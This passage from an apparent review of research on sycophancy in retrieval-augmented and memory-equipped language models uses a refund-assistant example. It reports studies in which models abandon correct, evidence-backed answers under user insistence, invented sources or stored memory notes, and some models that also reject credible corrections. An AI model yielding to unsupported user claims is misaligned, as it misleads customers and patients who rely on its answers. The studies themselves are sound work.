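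A confident wrong answer from the assistant earlier in the conversation often misled models more than an insistent user did. When the passages were on topic but lacked the answer, Qwen3.5 adopted the assistant's earlier wrong answer 37.9% of the time, Gemma 50.0%, gpt-oss 63.0% and Nemotron 88.9%. In a smaller test with similar passages and no claim, no model gave that wrong answer more than twice in 18 responses.

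A refund assistant could easily end up in this position. A search might return the pages on sending goods back and receiving refunds but miss the clause with the time limit. Both pages would pass a test for relevance. If the customer insisted that the limit was 60 days, a model like Nemotron would probably agree, and its reply would appear to rest on company documents.

### Speaker, wording and request

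The insisting message differs from the confident assistant's answer because the user makes the claim, words it differently, and asks for confirmation. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the effect comes from who makes the claim.

The request for confirmation itself affects abstention rates, because "I cannot confirm that" is a sensible reply to it and the scoring counts that reply as an abstention. When on-topic passages lacked the answer, the insisting user raised abstention by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5. Abstention is the right response to such passages, so the insistence improved both models' behaviour in that respect. It would be hard to call this a sign that the models resist users in general, since abstention might not have risen if the user had simply stated the same claim.

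In some later runs with search, Pagadala and colleagues did separate the effect of who was speaking from the effect of the wording. When a user and an assistant offered a hedged guess in slightly different words, the two models in the comparison adopted the user's guess 7 points more often. When both used the same sentence, the average difference was zero, with an interval of 6 points in either direction. Qwen3.5 followed the user more often, and Nemotron followed the assistant more often. Those runs used hesitant guesses, so they don't show what would happen if a user and an assistant both insisted in the same words.

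Other benchmarks resemble *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* in this respect. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines several sycophancy benchmarks and finds that each one fixes the wording of its challenge, the number of turns and whether the user names an answer. If a benchmark never varies its script, its results can't show whether a model yields to disagreement in general or only to that script.

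The drop from the no-claim condition is still meaningful. It measures the effect of the complete message on the assistant, with the question and passages held constant. A company would want to know that effect even if nobody could say which part of the message caused it.

### Getting the passage into the context

In the experiments above, the researchers chose the passages and put them in the prompt, but a search agent has to find and open them itself. Pagadala and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 and Nemotron as search agents on the same document collection, usually after the assistant had offered a hedged wrong guess. No user disputed the evidence in the main search tests, which instead show how often an agent would have decisive evidence in its context when a dispute began.

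Each search listed five documents with a title and a preview of 500 characters, and the agent could open any of them. It had 20 rounds to search and read. In one set of runs on 100 questions, the wrong guess raised the share of final answers that matched it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. In eight of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that adopted the guess, the searches had listed a page that the labellers had marked as containing the answer, but the agent had opened such a page in only three. The searches had listed no such page in any of the 21 Nemotron runs that adopted the guess.

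When each search returned 20 documents instead of five, the share of gold pages that the agents found rose by 8.6 points. But they did not open a gold page more often, and accuracy changed by an estimated 0.5 points, with an interval from −5.0 to 6.0.

In a smaller set of runs on 25 or 26 questions per model, the researchers intervened directly. In some runs they put a gold page at the top of the first list of results. In others they put the decisive passage itself into the prompt before the agent began. Each range below gives the lower and higher rate from the runs with and without the wrong guess:

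| | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a decisive page, normal search | 24–32% | 8–19% |
| Opened a decisive page, gold page listed first | 36–40% | 38–46% |
| Accuracy gain from listing the gold page first | 22.0 points | 10.0 points |
| Accuracy gain from putting the passage in the prompt | 57.1 points | 26.0 points |

Even when the right page was at the top of the list, the agents opened a decisive page in fewer than half of the runs. Nemotron's gain from having that page first is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Putting the decisive passage in the prompt helped both agents much more. That passage also beat a neutral one by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, so the benefit did not come simply from receiving extra text.

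In 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passage already in the prompt, Nemotron kept searching until it reached the limit and returned no answer, a failure unrelated to agreeing with the user. It was right in 21 of the 26 cases where it gave an answer that the scoring software could read. The software rejected some answers because the model had written them in bold. Correcting for this adds four right answers to Nemotron's total in these runs and changes none of the comparisons.

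A company with a short refund policy could easily act on this result by including the whole policy in every prompt about refunds, so the assistant would never have to decide whether to open it. A collection of 100,000 documents is too large to include in full, so the system would still have to choose which passage to use.

### Older models, vaguer questions, weaker evidence

Pagadala and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 almost entirely ignored the user's insistence when they had good evidence, whereas Koneru and colleagues found large failures across many models. The models' age probably explains part of the difference. The climate test used the older Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, and most of the older models were also much smaller.

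Size can't be the main factor among the newer models. Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron 3 Nano have about 35 and 30 billion parameters, and both use about 3 billion for each token, yet one lost 3.5 points when the user insisted and the other lost 32.9. Differences in training may matter more than size, but neither experiment isolated their effect.

The questions also differ. A confidence rating is a judgment, and the boundary between "high" and "medium" is open to argument, so a user who proposes another rating can seem to be offering a second opinion. A person's name or the number of students at a school is either in the passage or not, which leaves less to argue about.

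The climate models also had to answer with a letter immediately, whereas Pagadala and colleagues let their models write up to 16,384 tokens before answering and let them abstain. Some of the climate models might have kept to the report's rating if they could have written out what the text said first.

Users have the least influence when the evidence settles the question. In the climate test, the two middle levels of evidence supported a rating without naming it. The complete passages used by Pagadala and colleagues contained the answer, but not necessarily every step needed to connect it to the question. They also ran a smaller test on nine questions, using excerpts that a language model had reviewed to check that they settled the question. Across five models, including Nemotron, none of the 180 responses gave the wrong answer being tested. Half of those responses followed a wrong guess,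 but the assistant had made that guess and hedged it, so an insistent user might have had more effect.

### Medical answers with and without the source

A direct way to test grounding is to ask a model the same questions under the same pressure, with and without the right answer in the context. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested five open models this way on 500 medical questions from US National Institutes of Health websites. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a plausible false claim for each question, and a physician checked the claims.

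In the grounded version, the system prompt contained the verified answer and a sentence identifying it as correct. This imitates a perfect search, since the system never has to find the document or choose between conflicting ones. The user stated the false claim either with the question or as a challenge to the model's first reply. The researchers also varied the user's claimed profession and whether the user cited invented sources. They repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 1.2 million trials.

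The figures below give the share of responses that sided with the false claim:

| Model | Claim with the question: ungrounded | Claim with the question: grounded | Challenge after the reply: ungrounded | Challenge after the reply: grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.60% | 0.02% | 0.60% | 0.25% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.20% | 0.10% | 3.45% | 2.02% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.60% | 3.13% | 9.16% | 8.20% |
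| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.85% | 1.83% | 9.78% | 9.17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 7.40% | 1.61% | 16.72% | 11.96% |
| All five | 3.73% | 1.34% | 7.80% | 6.30% |

Grounding lowered every rate. The overall rate fell by almost two-thirds when the claim came with the question, but by only a fifth when the user challenged a reply. In the second case, grounding hardly helped Qwen2.5-72B. It still abandoned the verified answer in 9.17% of trials, even though that answer was in its prompt and it had just given it correctly.

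The figures for challenges include only trials in which the model's first reply was correct, so the model needed the verified answer less. The figures for claims that came with the question aren't restricted this way. Without the verified answer, some models may have accepted a false claim because they couldn't produce the correct answer themselves. Part of the large drop with grounding may therefore come from supplying that answer, not from making the models more resistant to the user's claims.

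A different bias affects the figures for challenges. First replies were correct 96.6% of the time with the verified answer and 83.4% without it. The grounded trials therefore included more questions that the models could not have answered alone, and the models may have been easier to talk out of those answers. Ping and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusts for the question and the answering model. After this adjustment, removing the verified answer multiplied the odds of giving in by 2.30 when the user challenged a reply and by 4.93 when the claim came with the question. Odds are the probability of giving in divided by the probability of not giving in. Grounding looks more useful against challenges in the adjusted results than in the raw percentages.

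Results also differed widely between topics, which the averages don't show. On 45 questions about how common diseases are and who is at risk, models sided with the false claim in 20.2% of ungrounded trials and 13.7% of grounded ones. In the other four groups of questions, the grounded rates were between 1.1% and 4.9%. Many questions in the first group have numerical answers, as the refund question does, and models may replace a number more easily than a description of symptoms. The researchers did not test that explanation.

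The effect of citing invented sources depended on when the user cited them. Citing several with the original question raised the rate from 1.99% to 3.08%, but citing several when challenging a reply lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67%. That drop may come partly from the question at the end of the message, because the user asked "Are you sure about your previous answer?" in the challenge without sources but asked the model to reconsider in the versions with them.

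GPT-OSS-120B judged all the responses, including its own. It agreed closely with two human raters on a sample of 480. This makes a large error in the overall pattern unlikely but doesn't rule out a bias in its own favour. It is also unclear whether challenges generally cause more sycophancy than claims that come with the question. According to Ping and colleagues, an earlier benchmark, SycEval, used the same source of medical questions and found more sycophancy when the claim came with the question.

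Another medical experiment, *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), gives models the same clinical facts while separately varying how wrong the patient's own diagnosis is and how the patient argues for it. The models responded to how the patient argued, not to how wrong the diagnosis was. Medical training and larger size made models change their leading diagnosis less often, but did not prevent it entirely.

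Medical evidence can also be an image. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews work on medical models that read both scans and text, and cites benchmarks in which models gave in to user pressure despite what the image showed. It also cites a 2026 study by Aranya and Desai that reported a trade-off between grounding and sycophancy when the user pushed back once. If that result holds more widely, improving a model's use of evidence may not make it more likely to keep to that evidence when a user disagrees.

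### Evidence that arrives after the pressure

In the medical test, the verified answer was in the prompt from the start and the challenge came last. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) put the challenge first. A user argued for a wrong answer more and more insistently over several turns, then asked the model to ignore that pressure and answer from the facts. Seven open models with up to 14 billion parameters answered 500 multiple-choice questions from each of two benchmarks, one on popular misconceptions and one on academic subjects.

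Asking the models to ignore the earlier pressure often failed. Across all models and questions, 36.8% of answers were correct and 41.2% matched the user's wrong answer. Another version kept the earlier conversation in the context but added a block of trusted evidence to the prompt. Correct answers rose to 92.9%, and answers matching the user's wrong answer fell to 4.3%.

Shnaidman also measured how much of the user's influence remained, by comparing probabilities with those from a fresh conversation:

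Δ = p(wrong answer after the pressure) − p(wrong answer in a fresh conversation)

The average was 0.303 after the request alone and −0.055 with the evidence. A negative value means the user's answer was less likely than if the user had never mentioned it. This can happen because the evidence also corrected mistakes the models would have made without any pressure.

These results show what evidence can do under very favourable conditions. Shnaidman built the evidence from the benchmarks' own answers, so it was always correct and relevant. No one challenged the model after it had read the evidence. The models' replies during the argument also stayed in the context, so some of the influence that the evidence removed may have come from the models' tendency to repeat themselves.

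Taken together with the medical results, the experiment raises the possibility that order matters. Strong evidence almost eliminated the effect of pressure that came before it, but had a weaker effect on a challenge that came after it. The models, questions and wording also differed, so only a test that moved the same evidence to different points in the same conversation could establish that order matters. A company could easily run this test, because software can add the refund clause again after each customer message.

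### Commercial models

Few studies appear to compare models' answers with and without evidence. Ping and colleagues list five earlier studies of medical sycophancy, of which four did not vary grounding and one varied it only in part. Koneru and colleagues, Pagadala and colleagues, Ping and colleagues, and Shnaidman all used open models in their experiments, and Ping and colleagues say it is unknown whether their own results apply to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

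*SWAY* (2026) includes a test of Claude Sonnet on debatable questions, with evidence for the claim, evidence against it, or no evidence. When instructed to reason step by step, the model had a sycophancy score close to zero in all three cases. It agreed more often when the evidence supported the claim and less often when the evidence refuted it, as it should. But the score was already near zero without evidence, so there was almost no room for evidence to improve it.

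Xiao and Yu tested search agents, including Claude Opus 5 and two GPT-5.6 models. The agents always had documents to search, so the experiment can't show how the models would have treated the user's wrong hypothesis without them. Shapira and colleagues also tested frontier models of 2026, but they compared a suggestion from the user with the same suggestion from a trusted source. This measures whom a model follows, not whether evidence makes it less likely to defer to the user.

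## Why does a model treat a user's statement as evidence, and when should it?

The support assistant might accept the customer's figure of 60 days for either of two main reasons. Training may have rewarded agreement, so the model favours answers the customer will like. Or the model may treat any assertion about refunds in its context as evidence, whoever made it, and give this one too much weight.

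The first explanation is more common. It fits the finding by Sharma and colleagues that human raters prefer responses that agree with the user. It also suggests that a user's claim should have special influence, which might weaken if the user will never see the answer. Shapira and colleagues argue for the second explanation, describing sycophancy as a failure of in-context updating, the general process by which a model revises its answer when the prompt contains new information. If they are right, a claim from a textbook or a stranger should also change the model's answers, and better-supported claims should change them more often. An assistant also needs this process to use a retrieved refund clause.

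### The same wrong answer from different sources

Shapira and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard questions from many fields. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly, then added a sentence in favour of a wrong option. To make that option tempting, they chose the wrong answer that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, found most plausible. They attributed the claim to one of these sources:

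- the user
- another person with no stated expertise, such as a friend
- an expert, such as a professor who teaches the subject
- a reference work, such as a standard textbook
- several independent sources that agreed
- a lookup tool that the model itself called

Every type of source led models to abandon correct answers, but credible outside sources did so far more often than the user. The user had more influence than the person with no stated expertise, so being the user still mattered somewhat. In another version, the prompt gave the source's past accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%, and models followed the source more often as that figure rose.

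Tool results were especially persuasive, but a user's report that the tool had returned an answer swayed most models nearly as much. A customer could therefore sway a model by writing, "Your refund checker says 60 days." Giving such a report some extra weight is reasonable, since a real lookup is better evidence than an unsupported belief. But the customer may have misread or invented the result, and the model can't tell from the message alone.

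The researchers also set the user against an outside source. In one prompt, a university professor gave one wrong answer and the user believed a different wrong answer. Each pair of answers appeared twice, with the roles swapped, so that the result would not depend on which answer was more plausible. When models abandoned the correct answer, they sided with the more trustworthy source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. A model that put the user's approval first would have sided with the user more often.

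### An answer the user will never see

Next, Shapira and colleagues varied who would see the answer. They told the model either that the user would see it and could reply, or that only a private grader would see it. Either way, they told the model that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim moved answers towards the wrong option by a similar amount in both conditions.

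The models might have ignored the information about the audience, so the researchers asked them who would receive the response. They also had the models choose between two actions. In one version, "RELAY" earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while "SAFE" earned 0.4 points either way, so the best choice depended on who would receive the response. According to the researchers, these checks showed that the models could identify the audience and used that information when it was relevant.

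The result is evidence against the idea that models agree in order to please whoever is reading. It is weaker evidence about how the tendency arose, because training on human ratings could have made agreement a fixed habit that persists when no user is present. Both prompts also included a statement that approval would not affect the score, which may have removed any incentive to seek approval in either condition. Training for approval could still explain why models give users' claims too much weight, even if they use a general process to weigh those claims.

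### Removing a thousand weights

Shapira and colleagues tested whether sycophancy and other updating use the same parts of a model by removing some of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that supported sycophancy. They needed access to the weights, so they used two older open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers collected 512 sycophantic answers from each model and estimated how much less likely those answers would become without each weight:

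effect of removing w ≈ −w · ∂ℓ/∂w

- w is the value of the weight.
- ℓ is the loss, which is higher when the model finds the answer less likely.
- ∂ℓ/∂w is how fast the loss changes as the weight changes.

They averaged this estimate over the 512 answers and excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary factual questions and instructions. Of the model's billions of weights, they then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining ones to zero. None of the examples they used to select the weights contained a claim from an outside source.

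On new questions with the same kinds of user claim, Llama changed its answer in 37.5% of cases, down from 57.4%, and Qwen in 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Most other abilities changed little, although Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 67.9% to 64.3%.

The models also became less responsive to reliable sources. The table shows how much a claim raised the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), of the answer it supported, where p is that answer's probability.

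| Claim | Llama: before | Llama: after | Qwen: before | Qwen: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User gives a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source gives a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Reliable source gives the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the intervention weakened useful corrections by 53% and the user's false claims by only 35%. It was more selective in Qwen, where it weakened useful corrections by 25% and false claims by 42%.

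The researchers then repeated the selection using only examples in which a model followed a reliable source. The overlap with the original weights was 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen. Repeating the original selection with new examples of sycophancy gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, while selecting weights for factual recall gave about 1%. Sycophancy and following a reliable source therefore depend on only some of the same weights, so it may be possible to reduce one with less damage to the other. The intervention had no consistent effect on flattering feedback or emotional validation, which may have different causes.

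### Experts, job titles and records

The apparent source of a claim also mattered in other experiments, but their results differ on which sources have more influence. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four models that friends, experts or other language models had already answered the same yes-or-no question. In one of their three tests, the prompt also contained a passage about the question, and the models were wrong on 10–12% of these questions when they saw no one else's answer. When nine experts had supposedly all given the wrong answer, the models followed them in 36.5% of cases, compared with 16.0% for nine other language models. Friends had about the same effect as language models.

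The passage thus offered only limited protection against a user's claim that experts agreed, made in sentences such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question." Nobody had consulted any experts, and the researchers made the supposed answers right only half the time.

By contrast, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found that a user's credentials made almost no difference. They tested seven open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters on academic multiple-choice questions. On average, the models agreed with a user's wrong belief 63.7% of the time. Describing the user as a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced expert changed each model's rate by at most 4.4%. Opinions in the first person ("I believe") produced 13.6% more sycophancy on average than opinions about someone else ("they believe").

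Both teams found that a claim has more influence when it comes from the user than when it comes from an ordinary third party. But Wang and colleagues found that even an expert had less influence in the third person, whereas Shapira and colleagues found that an outside expert had far more influence than the user. Newer models can't fully explain the difference, because Shapira and colleagues still found that reliable sources had more influence than the user in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which both teams tested. Their prompts for this test stressed reliability, with phrases such as "a strong record of accuracy", and that may have mattered more than a job title. The two teams also used different questions.

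Wang and colleagues also looked inside Llama to see where the user's opinion took effect. At each of the model's layers, or processing steps, they estimated which answer it would give if it stopped there. When the prompt contained no opinion, the model began to prefer the correct answer around layers 16–19 of 32. When the prompt included the user's wrong opinion, that preference never became strong, and the user's answer was ahead by about layer 19. Replacing the activity in the last layer with activity from a prompt without the opinion reduced sycophancy by 36%. These results show where the effect occurs but not which of the two explanations is right, since either could produce a late change in the preferred answer.

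The test included OPT and Pythia, two raw language models that nobody had tuned on human ratings, so such tuning can't explain their agreement. They may have agreed partly because they lacked the knowledge to answer correctly.

In *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, Li and colleagues (2025) named a related pattern in RAG "authority bias". *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) connects it to how systems present stored information. Bronder asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of an invented item and allowed it to abstain. The model's only information about the item was a false code in the conversation.

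In the first study, the model gave the false code in 14 of 24 trials when the code appeared in a tool result, and in none of 22 usable trials when it appeared in an earlier assistant message. Marking the record "unchecked" in its metadata did not help, and the model still gave the false code in 15 of 24 trials. The mark also reduced the model's use of correct records from 11 of 12 trials to 3. The gap was smaller in a repeat four days later, when the model gave the false code in 7 of 24 trials with the tool result and 0 of 24 with the assistant message.

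Bronder's third study suggests that the tool format was not the cause. This time, the user announced two records in advance, one from the tool and one in ordinary text. Claude gave the false code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it and in all 60 when the text did. This fits the finding that a user's report of a tool result is nearly as persuasive as the result itself. A record may influence a model because the conversation presents it as relevant information, regardless of the channel.

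The instructions may also explain much of the result. They told Claude to treat the records as available context, and in the third study to inspect both, so giving the code from a record may have been a sensible way to complete the task. The experiments had one author, one model and one artificial task, so they are weak evidence about authority in general.

Pagadala and colleagues found no average difference between a hesitant guess from the user and the same guess from the assistant. This counts against another possible explanation for sycophancy, a general preference for the user over the assistant.

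### What a customer may know

An assistant should still consider what users say, because the evidence store contains only what someone has recorded, and a customer may know something that nobody has recorded.

Customers know their own circumstances. If a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken, the refund policy can't confirm or refute it. The customer's statement may be the only evidence available, so the assistant should use it to decide which part of the policy applies. The assistant might then ask for a photograph before approving a refund.

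A customer may also know about a change that hasn't been added to the stored records, such as a longer refund period announced that morning. Or a record may be wrong. If the order system lists a jacket as a clearance item but the customer has a receipt showing the full price, the receipt is a reason to doubt the record.

When a customer makes an unsupported claim about the general policy, the stored record is normally the better source. The claim is still some evidence, because some customers who mention 60 days will have read a new notice, although many will have misremembered the policy or confused it with another shop's. How much the claim should count depends on how often the record is wrong and how much more often customers make the claim when it is true than when it is false.

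### How far one claim should move the answer

Bayes' rule combines these two quantities:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the claim is if it is true than if it is false.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the refund record is outdated and the period is now 60 days. Suppose also that 45% of customers who ask about refunds would mention 60 days if that were the current period, and 5% would mention it if it were not. The claim is then nine times likelier if it is true:

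- Odds before the claim: 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 0.020
- Odds after the claim: 0.020 × 9 ≈ 0.18
- Probability after the claim: 0.18 / 1.18 ≈ 16%

Counting conversations gives the same result. Out of 10,000 conversations, the record would be outdated in 200, and 90 of those customers would mention 60 days. The record would be correct in the other 9,800, and 490 of those customers would mention 60 days. Of the 580 customers who make the claim, 90 are right, or about 16%.

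The customer's claim has made it about eight times as likely that the record is outdated, so the assistant should look for a newer notice or check the record's date, which takes almost no effort. But the stored figure still has an 84% probability of being right, so the claim should not reverse the answer. Granting the refund on the claim alone would make sense only if a wrongful refusal were more than about five times as bad as a wrongful refund. In a separate run of Bronder's colour task, Claude Opus 5 had a reliable checking tool, used it in all 144 conversations and gave the right answer every time.

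The ratio of nine would be too high if customers often claimed a longer period because they would benefit from it. With a ratio of three, the probability would be only 6%. A copy of a dated company notice would justify a much higher ratio. If it were 500 times more likely to appear when the period had changed than when it had not, the probability would rise from 2% to 91%, and the assistant should be prepared to change its answer.

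Repeating the claim adds almost no evidence. A customer who has said that refunds run for 60 days is likely to say it again, whether right or wrong. If 95% of customers who are right would repeat the claim, and 90% of those who are wrong would too, the likelihood ratio for the repetition is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. The probability that the claim is true rises from 15.5% to 16.2%.

An assistant that counted the repeat as separate evidence would multiply by nine again, reaching 62% after the second message and 94% after the third without learning anything new about the policy. Naphade's models made a similar mistake when they gave ten paraphrases of one document at least as much weight as ten separate sources. A second customer making the same claim would add more evidence than the first customer repeating it, unless both had read the same mistaken forum post.

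In real conversations, nobody knows these probabilities exactly. Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging whether a change of answer is reasonable, without assuming that language models calculate this way. They leave open how much weight a model should give a user's confidence or claimed expertise, because that depends on the system's purpose and the stakes.

### Models that resist everyone

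A model can avoid accepting false claims by rarely changing its answers. Shapira and colleagues tested for this by having the user or a reliable source correct a wrong answer on half of the questions and contradict a right answer on the other half.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

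Opus 5 followed the user much less often than Sonnet 5 (first column), but it also rejected most suggestions from credible sources (second column), even when they would have corrected a mistake. Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all suggestions from credible sources but also followed the user most of the time. An ideal model would usually accept suggestions from credible sources and rarely follow the user, at least when the user offers only an assertion.

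Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem in this test. A model that accepted every suggestion would correct all its wrong answers and lose all its right ones, while a model that rejected every suggestion would keep all its original answers, and both would finish with half the questions right.

Opus 5's caution also depends on the task. The model already had its own answers to MMLU-Pro's academic questions, but it had none in Bronder's colour task, where it followed nearly every announced record. A support assistant that has failed to retrieve the refund clause is in a situation closer to the colour task.

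Instructions against sycophancy had the same side effect. Shapira and colleagues gave models system prompts that warned against deferring to the user and did not mention other sources. Models that followed the user less after this also followed reliable sources less. In the frontier models, the correlation between the two reductions was 0.87. For Llama-3.1-8B, one such prompt cut the rate of changed answers from 57.4% to 21.8%, but it also lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 35.9% on ordinary MMLU questions, which contained no claim to resist.

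### Training against yielding

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the two kinds of change separately. When a model first answered correctly, the user proposed a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" When it first answered wrongly, the next message supplied a note with supporting evidence. They calculated two rates:

- unsupported yielding = right answers that became wrong under pressure / all initially right answers
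- rational updating = wrong answers that became right with evidence / all initially wrong answers

They also presented the same note as the user's own belief, by replacing "Here is a reference note" with "I think". These are the averages for four open models on four sets of questions, which covered misconceptions, little-known facts, fact-checking and arithmetic:

| Model | Unsupported yielding | Rational updating, reference note | Rational updating, user's claim |
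|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models often gave up a correct answer because of an unsupported claim, yet they used real evidence less when it appeared to come from the user. A support assistant with this pattern could accept a customer's unsupported claim of 60 days and then give too little weight to a notice the customer pasted in. The words "I think" may account for part of the drop in the models' use of evidence, since they make the note sound less certain as well as attributing it to the user.

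Ma and colleagues then trained each model to prefer keeping a correct answer under pressure. On the fact-checking questions, this reduced Llama-3.1-8B's yielding by 32.9 percentage points but also reduced its rational updating by 53.7 points. The two Llama models and Gemma each showed a similar trade-off on three of the four question sets. For Qwen3-8B, which had yielded least before the training, the training increased yielding on all four.

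Training on both goals at once worked better but not reliably. It still failed to improve both behaviours together on one question set for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, two for Llama-3.2-3B and three for Qwen3-8B. The best results show that the trade-off can be avoided. On questions about little-known facts, joint training reduced Llama-3.1-8B's yielding by 46.9 points and raised its rational updating by 13.5. Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same components inside the models drove both behaviours, as the experiment with removed weights had suggested.

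### Deciding what counts as new evidence

A test of sycophancy has to distinguish a user's attitude from any evidence that comes with it. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) try to keep new evidence out of the test. They chose 349 claims about the world on which an ordinary user would be unlikely to know anything that a model did not, such as the claim that daily social media use increases teenagers' anxiety and depression by more than a stated amount. Language models then wrote 32 messages for each claim, expressing different degrees of belief or doubt, and were told not to introduce relevant new evidence.

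GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which had written the messages, then checked each one for substantive new evidence or reasoning. A message was excluded if either model found any. They flagged 0.6% and 1.5% of the messages. Their labels matched 98.4% of the time, but mostly because both usually found nothing. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. The screen is therefore less reliable than the 98.4% suggests, although the earlier precautions had left few messages for it to exclude.

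The score measures how strongly a model's expressed belief follows the user's:

logit(c) = α + β · logit(v) + error

- v is the probability that the user's message seems to give the claim.
- c is the probability that the model's reply seems to give it.
- logit converts a probability into log-odds.
- α is the model's starting point for that claim.
- β is the slope. The Pander Score is its average over all claims, multiplied by 100.

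At a score of 20, the model's expressed belief shifts a fifth as far as the user's on the log-odds scale. For example, if the model's reply rates a claim 50% likely when the user is neutral, it would rate the claim about 61% likely when the user sounds 90% sure.

Botas and colleagues scored conversational messages separately from instructions, in which the user sets a task that takes the claim for granted. For the instructions, they kept only cases in which it clearly mattered whether the claim was true:

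| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

All 18 models in the full test deferred more when following instructions. "Write a confirmation of my 60-day refund" may therefore be riskier than "I think refunds run for 60 days", even though both contain the same error. A model doesn't have to refuse such a task. In one example, Claude Fable 5 wrote the health sign the user requested but corrected an exaggerated figure in it. The exact scores depend on which models judge the messages and replies, but the rankings changed little with different judges.

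The test deliberately excludes cases where users know more than the system. A customer's report of a broken parcel, or of a notice published that morning, would be new evidence. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that an unreasonably rigid model could score well and still ignore such evidence. A score near zero therefore would not show whether a support assistant would check its records after a customer pasted in the new notice. That would require a second test, in which the notice is real and the model should update its answer.

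## How do user claims get into the store itself?

A user's claim can outlast the conversation if the assistant has a long-term memory, a set of notes that it keeps from past conversations and retrieves in later ones. Suppose the customer insists for several messages that refunds run for 60 days, and the assistant correctly answers "30 days" each time. A typical memory system then works in four steps:

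1. A language model reads the conversation and extracts short notes. One of them reads "The refund window is 60 days."
2. Software stores the note under the customer's account, often with an embedding so that later searches can find it.
3. Next month, the customer asks, "How long do I have to return a jacket?" A search retrieves the note because it concerns refunds.
4. The software inserts the note into the context, usually in a list of memories above the new question.

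The note leaves out that the customer made the claim and that the assistant rejected it. If the search for policy pages misses the 30-day clause, the note may be the only text in the context that gives a refund period. If the search finds the clause, the note looks like a second, conflicting record.

Mem0 stores notes as plain text, Zep arranges them in a graph, and MemOS adds information such as dates. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini seem to skip the search and put a fixed set of notes into the context at the start of each conversation.

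Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, describe the process with two formulas, given here in simplified form:

M = Extract(D)

y = G(q, Retrieve(q, M))

- D is the collection of past conversations.
- M is the set of notes.
- q is the new question.
- G is the language model that writes the answer y.

The customer's claim is in D, so it can affect y even if q is neutral. This complicates the usual test for sycophancy, because the question about the jacket contains no claim to remove. A developer who saw only that question and the answer "60 days" would probably think the error was a hallucination.

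### Full conversations and extracted notes

Bensal and colleagues measured the effect of such notes with their benchmark MIST (Memory Influence on Sycophancy Tests). It contains 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 everyday moral dilemmas. For each one, a language model invented a misconception that would lead to a wrong answer. Two language models then played a user who held the misconception and an assistant who politely corrected it, each sending up to four messages.

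Five models later answered the original question, either with the whole conversation in the context or with only the notes that a memory system had made from it. These are the sycophancy rates on the moral dilemmas, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Full conversation | Mem0 notes | MemOS notes | Zep notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
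| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

Bensal and colleagues summarise the increase as "up to 40%" without saying whether they mean percentage points. They must mean points, because a relative increase of 40% would take Kimi K2.5 from 16.2% to only 22.7%. Even so, 40 points understates the largest increases, since Mem0 raised the five rates by 35 to 54 points.

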